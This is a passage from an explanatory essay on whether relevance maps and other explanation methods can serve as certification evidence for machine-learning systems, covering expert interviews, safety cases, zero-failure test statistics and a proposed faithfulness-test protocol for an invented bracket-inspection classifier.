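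The experts also described why projects failed. Sometimes the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations or had no time for them, or nobody had the expertise to check whether a correlation revealed by an explanation was real. Some methods gave different results when repeated, and the experts saw too little research on time series, the usual form of data in machine monitoring. Many were sceptical about using explanations to build trust among end users, because a user who doesn't understand the model has to trust an explanation method they don't understand either.

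Some experts expected explanations to have little influence on certification. They pointed to other measures, such as thresholds for a model's performance, or believed that explanations of complex systems can't be robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted certification to include them. They reasoned that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations help to find defects early. They still saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof of specific properties), with human inspectors still involved.

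Almost all the experts thought that explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. But they also wanted clear requirements and specific metrics, so that companies would know how to comply. These are hard to set for explainability as a whole, because it includes how well a reader understands the explanation. Faithfulness is easier to measure, as long as the standard specifies the inputs, the changes made to them, the fill and the comparison with random order. A standard could set a threshold for faithfulness alone, though this would not measure understanding.

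Two of the experts raised a more basic problem. Certifiers check whether evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but have no process for checking whether it is correct. A certifier reading a strength report for a steel bolt can assume that the laboratory's number describes the bolt. But a heatmap can misrepresent the model even when the manufacturer computes it honestly with software that works as designed. Fresz and colleagues therefore ask who should be responsible for correctness. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee it with current methods, and certifiers would need detailed knowledge of AI and explanation methods to examine how the evidence was produced.

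Another expert pointed out that trained models break two assumptions behind ordinary software testing: that a test on a few inputs stands for a whole class of similar inputs, and that competent programmers don't write software that fails at random. A heatmap has the same weakness as a single test. If a network handles two nearly identical photographs differently, an assessor can learn little about the second from an explanation of the first.

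The interviews are good evidence of what specialists worry about, but weaker evidence of how common each opinion is, because Fresz and colleagues recruited people from their own networks. Since the answers converged on two positions, they expect that more interviews with similarly informed people would add nothing. That may be true within these networks, but aviation regulators or machine builders in other countries might answer differently. The interviews also took place before the AI Act came into force, when companies had little experience of applying it.

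### The case for a larger role

*Explainable AI* (2026), a perspective paper on using AI in science and engineering, argues that explainability should be "a core scientific instrument for certifying and auditing AI systems". It contrasts "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding". An assessor who relies on performance alone may not know where the model stops being valid, how it fails, what biases it has or who is liable for an error. Explanations would make decisions traceable and let engineers correct unsafe behaviour before it causes harm.

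The criticism of performance testing is sound. Both horse classifiers scored well on test photographs, although one relied on source tags. The product-inspection model of Kauffmann and colleagues also did well until different resizing software removed the fine detail it used. Certification based only on the original test scores would have missed both faults, which relevance maps helped researchers find.

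The proposed remedy is less secure, because "trust by understanding" assumes that the explanation is accurate. An unfaithful heatmap may make an assessor feel they understand the model better when they know no more about it than before. That could be worse than relying on performance alone if it led them to accept fewer tests. The paper also suggests that explanations could let doctors make final decisions with more confidence, but trials with clinicians have shown that people can follow a faulty model even when its explanations show the fault.

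A larger role for explanations is easier to defend where somebody checks the result. A principle in EASA's 2026 conference paper could help to separate these uses from others, though EASA applies it to AI-based tools in approved organisations and not specifically to explanation software. Under this principle, a tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that it is reliable enough for its task, if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

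Under this principle, an engineer could use almost any heatmap method to look for shortcuts, since an experiment on the model would confirm or reject each suspicion. A manufacturer who submitted heatmaps as proof that a detector responds to people would first have to show that the method is reliable for that detector. The same would apply if the manufacturer used heatmaps that reveal nothing suspicious as a reason to run fewer tests.

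## What evidence a certification file would need

A certification file is the set of documents a manufacturer gives an assessor to show that a system is fit for use. An assurance case, often called a safety case, organises the file into an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), European engineers have relied on safety cases for decades, and British regulation requires them for nuclear energy.

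An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test, and then attach evidence such as test reports. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to a claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a camera station is acceptably safe for finding cracked brackets in one factory. The case might rest on four narrower claims:

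| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The station misses at most 1% of cracked brackets | Tests on brackets that the developers never saw |
| It rejects brackets because of cracks, not because of a stamp or paint mark | Tests with edited photographs, perhaps relevance maps that have passed a faithfulness test |
| The factory stays within the tested conditions | Records of lighting, moulds and camera settings |
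| A rejected bracket can't reach a customer | Tests of the conveyor and reject gate |

A faithfulness result is evidence only about the reason for the rejections. It can support the claim that the model relies on cracks in these conditions, but showing that the station is safe also requires the other three claims.

### Adding explanations to a safety argument

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, is the best-known method for building a safety case for a trained model. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument. In one example, a car must locate pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away, so the model is required to draw detection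 boxes no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, and developers must not see the verification data.

For a requirement such as interpretability, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts evaluate the explanations. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

Two of the York researchers, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, also worked on *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), which includes feature relevance as one piece of evidence in a worked safety argument. The paper concludes that explanations are not sufficient to assure safety, and recommends new ones whenever the model changes. However, its argument supports the choice of explanation method with stated reasons rather than a faithfulness test, so an assessor could accept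 every reason and still receive an inaccurate relevance map.

A fuller argument would include the missing assumption as a separate claim that, for this model, the map shows what the output depends on. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls such an addition a side claim and a recorded doubt about any part of the case a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example that the map would highlight cracks even if the network ignored them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, for example that the network rejects a sound bracket once someone draws a chalk circle on it. Searching for both helps to counter confirmation bias, which is an obvious risk when a file is full of sensible-looking heatmaps.

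Passing several tests may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling pieces of evidence without considering whether they depend on each other. A deletion test and an insertion test that use the same photographs and the same fill share most of their weaknesses, so passing both is only slightly stronger evidence than passing one.

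A safety case doesn't have to include explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete York-style case, with 34 pieces of documentation, for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The brake's models produce no explanations of their outputs.

### When a reliable model and a faithful map are not enough

A file may contain strong evidence that the model is accurate and that its maps are faithful. As Oh and Jin argue, this doesn't show that the model works as the phenomenon does, because neither kind of test examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Two models can pass both tests equally well even if only one works as the phenomenon does.

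Their most concrete example is a set of networks that detected a viral lung infection in chest X-rays. Relevance maps showed that the networks used, among other things, the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Researchers confirmed this by swapping the letters between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the letters predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps had accurately shown what the networks used throughout, but they did not distinguish a printed letter from diseased lung.

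Tests at new hospitals exposed that shortcut because the letters no longer predicted the diagnosis there. Oh and Jin then imagine a network that relies on how patients lie for the X-ray, where sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital anyone can test. More data of the same kind can't reveal this reliance, because the network gives the same answers as one that recognises the disease. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal it, but somebody has to know enough about the disease to arrange that case.

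A model that is right about every possible input could still compute its answers by steps unlike those in nature. A faithful explanation would describe the model's steps rather than those in nature.

The argument is sound, but the missing knowledge is often easy to get in a factory. Everyone there knows that a paint mark isn't a crack, so a faithful map that highlights paint is already useful. Oh and Jin allow for this, since they accept explanations as a source of hypotheses that other knowledge can support or refute. Their last example matters less for safety than for science, because if a station really classified every possible bracket correctly, a customer would have no reason to care how it did so.

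The stronger claim is necessary for safety when someone will act on the explanation as well as the output. For example, a technician might read a high coolant score as a diagnosis and replace the wrong part.

The stronger claim may also be necessary when a system will meet untested conditions. Suppose nearly all cracked brackets come from one old mould that leaves a rough surface, and the classifier detects the roughness instead of the cracks. It will pass every test until the foundry replaces the mould. The manufacturer could show that the classifier also responds to cracks on smooth brackets, or restrict the approval to brackets from the old mould and check which mould is in use. The restriction is less satisfying scientifically but can be enough for safety.

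### What a clean sample shows

An engineer tests the maps of 200 rejected brackets and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of a clean result is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
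|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A factory that rejects 1,000 brackets a day could therefore have 15 misleading maps a day and still be consistent with 200 clean audits.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, where each test can be very expensive. It mentions an argument that 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The simple formula requires 22, so the shorter test must use further assumptions, and a certification file would need to include a justification for them.

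A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is half that, 30,000 cases will contain 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 22%. Allowing some failures gives a good system a better chance of passing, but the test needs more cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an approximate 95% interval of p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of cases. If the observed rate is half the limit, n has to be about 77,000 for the whole interval to stay below the limit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) works through a similar test for a stop-sign detector. With 100,000 images, a limit of 0.2% and 99.99% confidence, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs, whereas a detector at the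 limit would miss 200 on average.

All these numbers assume independent cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can cluster. If x is the failure rate and λ is the probability that one failure follows another, then

probability of no failures in n tests = (1 − x) × [ 1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x) ]ⁿ⁻¹

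If the failure rate is 1.5% and the tests are independent, the probability of 200 clean results is about 5%. If λ is 0.9, the probability rises to 73%, so the same record gives very little reason to believe that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

Photographs from a production line cluster in this way because brackets from one casting batch share their metal, mould and lighting. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that the choice of unit can change the conclusion. They studied a car detector for laser-scanner data that discards its uncertain detections, and asked whether a cut-off chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still keeps wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. Their test can conclude that the target applies in the new condition, that it doesn't, or that there is too little data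 to tell. When they counted whole recordings as independent units, neither of two widely used datasets was large enough to show that any target limit was met. Counting single frames instead made the same data seem sufficient for definite verdicts, including failures at long distance and in rain.

The sample also has to resemble production. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a pass rate can misestimate a model's failure rate when some inputs are more likely to fail than others. Suppose the night shift makes 30% of the brackets but supplies only 10 of the 200 in the test. Ten results without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at night, regardless of the bound for the whole sample.

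A bound on misleading maps is also different from a bound on missed cracks. To show directly that the station misses at most 1 in 10,000 cracked brackets, the manufacturer would need to test 30,000 cracked brackets without a miss. If one bracket in 1,000 is cracked, the factory would have to make 30 million brackets to collect that many. The manufacturer could instead test 300 cracked brackets without a miss, which bounds the miss rate at 1%. If no more than one bracket in 1,000 is cracked, then at most about one in 100,000 of all brackets is cracked and gets past the camera. The manufacturer would also need evidence for the crack rate, but the factory can measure it.

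### A proposed protocol for one inspection station

The following proposed protocol is for an invented station, and its thresholds are illustrative. The station photographs cast brackets for forklift trucks, and version 3.2 of its classifier rejects those it classifies as cracked. Each bracket comes from one of two moulds and has a stamped serial number. The manufacturer wants to include RISE maps in the certification file as evidence of why the classifier rejects brackets.

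Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that each choice needs a justification from the explanation's use. Here the precise claim is:

*When version 3.2 rejects a cracked bracket from mould 1 or 2 under the station's own lamp, replacing the 5% of the bracket's surface that the map ranks highest with sound metal reverses the rejection in at least 95% of cases.*

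The choice of fill for the removed pixels depends on the claim being tested. In their case study of American credit refusals, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the applicant wants to know why the answer was no instead of yes. The equivalent comparison for the bracket is with an ordinary casting that the factory would accept, so the fill should have that casting's usual rough texture. Black pixels would create a bracket that the foundry could never make. The RISE maps were made with grey masks, so a test that fills with casting texture doesn't favour them by using the same fill.

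The manufacturer writes down these rules before anyone runs the test:

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Replace a region with the same region from a sound bracket made in the same mould, matched for brightness |
| Check on the change | The same replacement on 200 sound brackets turns at most 4 into rejects |
| Main test | 200 cracked brackets that the classifier rejected, each from a different casting batch; at most 4 rejections survive |
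| Random control | A region of the same shape, placed at random on the same bracket, reverses at most 100 rejections |
| Simple control | The 5% that an edge detector ranks highest reverses at most 100 |
| Randomised-model control | The 5% ranked highest by a RISE map of a network with random weights reverses at most 100 |
| Positive control | In a copy of the model that relies on a planted paint dot, the map's top 5% misses the dot in at most 4 of 200 photographs |
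| False-alarm control | For version 3.2 itself, the top 5% includes the dot in at most 100 of the same photographs |

The limit of 4 comes from the binomial distribution. If the map's true failure rate were 5%, 200 independent brackets would produce four or fewer failures only 2.6% of the time. Five or fewer would occur 6.2% of the time, which is too often for 95% confidence. The limit of 100 is a judgement, but it leaves a wide gap between the map, which must reverse at least 196 rejections, and anything that works without knowledge of the trained model.

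The size of the region also has to be fixed. Otherwise, a map could pass the test by marking half the bracket, since replacing half the surface would usually remove the crack. Patel and Jung found a similar problem with cut-offs, some of which met their limit in a new condition only by discarding most of the correct detections.

For the positive control, engineers add a paint dot to most of the cracked brackets in the training photographs and train a copy of the classifier on them. They then add the dot to photographs of sound brackets and confirm that the copy rejects at least 90% of them. They explain these rejections because the brackets have no crack and the dot is the only change. The dot tests only whether relevance maps reveal small, local shortcuts, which they have tended to reveal better than diffuse ones. To support a claim about lighting, engineers need to train another copy on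 photographs in which cracked brackets are slightly darker.

Edited photographs may differ from real ones in ways nobody notices. As a further check, the factory photographs 20 sound brackets, cracks them in a press and photographs them again. Editing the crack out of the second photograph should return the classifier's score to roughly its value for the first. Twenty successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so this check supports the editing method but doesn't replace the main test.

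Rare defects need their own result, because an average over all defects would hide the lack of evidence for them. Suppose the foundry has only 12 examples of cold shuts, flaws where two streams of molten metal met without joining. Even if all 12 tests succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 22%, so the result for cold shuts should be "not determined". The manufacturer can either collect at least 59 examples or leave cold shuts out of the claim and inspect for them in another way.

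The manufacturer also trains the classifier from four other random seeds and reports all five results. Version 3.2 has to pass because it is the model on sale. The other four results show whether the next version is likely to pass, but that version must still be tested itself.

The file records the exact weights, the number and size of the RISE masks, their random seed, and the versions of the camera, resizing and map software. The resizing version matters because a change to that software made Kauffmann and colleagues' product-inspection model miss many more defects. A new test follows retraining, a new mould or alloy, a different lamp or lens, an update to any of this software, or a customer's discovery of a cracked bracket. A separate team keeps the test photographs away from the developers, as Hawkins and colleagues require for verification data.

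### What each result would license

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Every rule is met | The file may include the precise claim, with its conditions, and engineers may use the maps to review rejections |
| More than 4 sound brackets become rejects after the replacement | The test is void, because the classifier reacts to the editing |
| The main test fails, but the replacement is sound | The maps are not evidence about this classifier, though separate tests of missed cracks remain valid |
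| A control reverses more than 100 rejections | The test doesn't show that the map depends on what the classifier learned, though the map may still help people find cracks |
| The main test passes, but the top regions cover the serial number | The classifier may use the stamp, so engineers edit only the stamp and hold the release until they know |
| The map misses the planted dot too often | A normal-looking map is no evidence against a shortcut |
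| The map marks the dot for version 3.2 too often | A highlighted mark is only a reason to run an experiment |

Even a complete pass doesn't show that the crack caused every rejection, because the top 5% of the surface may contain both a crack and a paint mark. Engineers can check this by replacing only the crack. That test needs an outline of the crack but no relevance map.

A complete pass also gives no information about the most dangerous error, which is accepting a cracked bracket that could injure a customer. The main test uses only brackets that the classifier rejected. The faithfulness result can help to explain those rejections, but the file still needs a separate test of missed cracks.

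Jia and colleagues recommend a lighter version of this approach for everyday use. Every deployed heatmap would come with a numerical faithfulness result, a comparison with a method such as RISE that works on any model, and a full description of how the test altered the images. This is easier to adopt than the protocol above, but without a planted fault it can't show how often the maps would reveal one.

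### Testing the suspected shortcut directly

If engineers already suspect a shortcut, they can test for it without a relevance map. To find out whether version 3.2 uses paint dots, they add a dot to 300 sound brackets and count how many change from accept to reject. If none do, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of sound brackets affected is 1%, for that kind of dot in those conditions. They should also add dots to cracked brackets, in case a dot makes the classifier accept them.

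This is better evidence than a relevance map because it measures the dot's effect on the decision. A map only estimates relevance, and that estimate needs its own faithfulness test. Swapping the letters on the chest X-rays was a direct test of this kind, with random patches of the same size as the control.

### Interpretable models

An interpretable model is one whose calculation people can follow without a separate explanation. Some of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed recommended such simple models wherever possible, and some thought AI was inappropriate for high-risk uses altogether.

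For the brackets, a network could measure the length of any crack, and a written rule could reject every bracket with a crack longer than 2 millimetres. The network would still be opaque and could still use a paint dot to guess that a crack was present, but an assessor could read the rule and check the measured lengths against microscope measurements.

This design is a simple form of a concept bottleneck, in which a model first predicts quantities that people understand and then computes its answer from them. Madsen and colleagues describe a later form with an extra channel for information that the named concepts leave out. This channel can keep accuracy high, but it could also carry a shortcut that the named concepts would not reveal. An assessor would need to know how much each decision depended on that channel.

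The manufacturer can train an interpretable crack-detection model and a non-interpretable one, then compare the cracks each misses. This would test the usual objection that interpretable models perform worse. Madsen and colleagues' interpretable language model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times more computation. This is good evidence that the loss in performance can be modest for language models, but it doesn't settle how large the loss would be for crack detection.

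Oh and Jin's argument applies here too. If engineers design a model to calculate wear from load and temperature, load and temperature will appear in its explanation because the engineers chose those inputs. Engineering knowledge and experiments are needed to establish whether wear really depends on them in the way the model calculates.

### Explanations with formal guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that an explanation has a stated property. *Why Not?* (2026) provides such guarantees for software that plans missions by optimisation. If the plan leaves out a requested task, the explanation lists the constraints that rule it out. The list must meet three conditions, all of which a computer can check: the constraints are in the model, together they make the task impossible, and removing any one of them makes it possible again.

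The method works because a planning model consists of explicit constraints, which a neural network doesn't have. A comparable guarantee for a classifier would name a set of inputs that, if held fixed, keeps the answer the same for any values of the other inputs within a stated range. Suppose the two-thermometer alarm sounds when the higher reading is more than 2.5 degrees above normal. When both thermometers read 3 degrees above normal, either reading alone guarantees the alarm. These two guarantees show that the sensors duplicate each other, which isn't clear from occlusion's zero scores or from equal Shapley values.

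A guarantee of this kind is much harder to obtain for images. Fresz and colleagues note that formal methods are often hard to apply to realistic networks because of the computation required. Hawkins and colleagues add that a proof can be correct but unhelpful. If a network provably keeps its answer for one image as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06, an engineer still doesn't know how it will perform in rain. Hawkins and colleagues therefore accept formal verification as evidence only with a written justification that the proved property represents the safety requirement. Formal verification is most promising for models with a few sensor inputs whose physical ranges engineers know.

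### Monitoring the operating domain

Every test described so far applies only to stated conditions, so the factory has to know when those conditions no longer hold. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car measures the light level and returns control to a human driver when the light is too low. They also recommend comparing incoming data with the training data and recording the model's errors in service.

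For the bracket station, a light sensor and a record of the current mould would cover two of the conditions in the claim. If the light or the mould fell outside the tested range, the conveyor could send brackets to a human inspector. This would protect customers from the classifier that relies on a rough surface, even if nobody found out that it did.

Monitoring can't detect errors that occur in normal conditions, and it covers only the quantities someone chose to measure, so it supplements testing rather than replacing it. A relevance map, by contrast, is optional. If the budget covers either a light sensor or a heatmap display but not both, the light sensor is the better purchase for safety.

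### The case for maps as a search tool

All these alternatives require someone to know what to test, measure or prove. Relevance maps can suggest a cause that nobody had thought of, as they did with the source tags in the horse photographs. An experiment on the model can then confirm or reject that cause.

A targeted test can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a rare bug. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on software engineering, calculates that a bug with a 1% failure rate requires 458 runs for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If a targeted test raises the failure rate to 30%, the same chance requires only 13 runs.

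The same arithmetic applies to a classifier. Suppose one cracked bracket in 30 has a paper label, and the classifier misses 30% of those. Labels then cause it to miss 1% of all cracked brackets, so random testing needs about 458 cracked brackets to expose the problem. If a map suggests that labels matter, the engineer can test 13 cracked brackets with labels instead. Even if maps suggest ten causes and nine are wrong, testing all ten takes 130 brackets.

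The advantage disappears if the suggestions are poor. If the best suggestion raises the failure rate only from 1% to 3%, each suggestion needs about 150 tests, and testing ten takes far more tests than random testing. Engineers who use maps may also focus on visible marks and overlook lighting or fine texture. Comparing error rates by shift, mould and camera takes little effort and can help engineers search for some of the causes that maps miss.

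A manufacturer can judge whether the search is worthwhile by recording how many suspicions came from maps, how many of those were confirmed by experiment, and how long the work took. The confirmed faults, their repairs and the experiments belong in the certification file, but the maps that prompted the experiments can stay in the engineers' notes.
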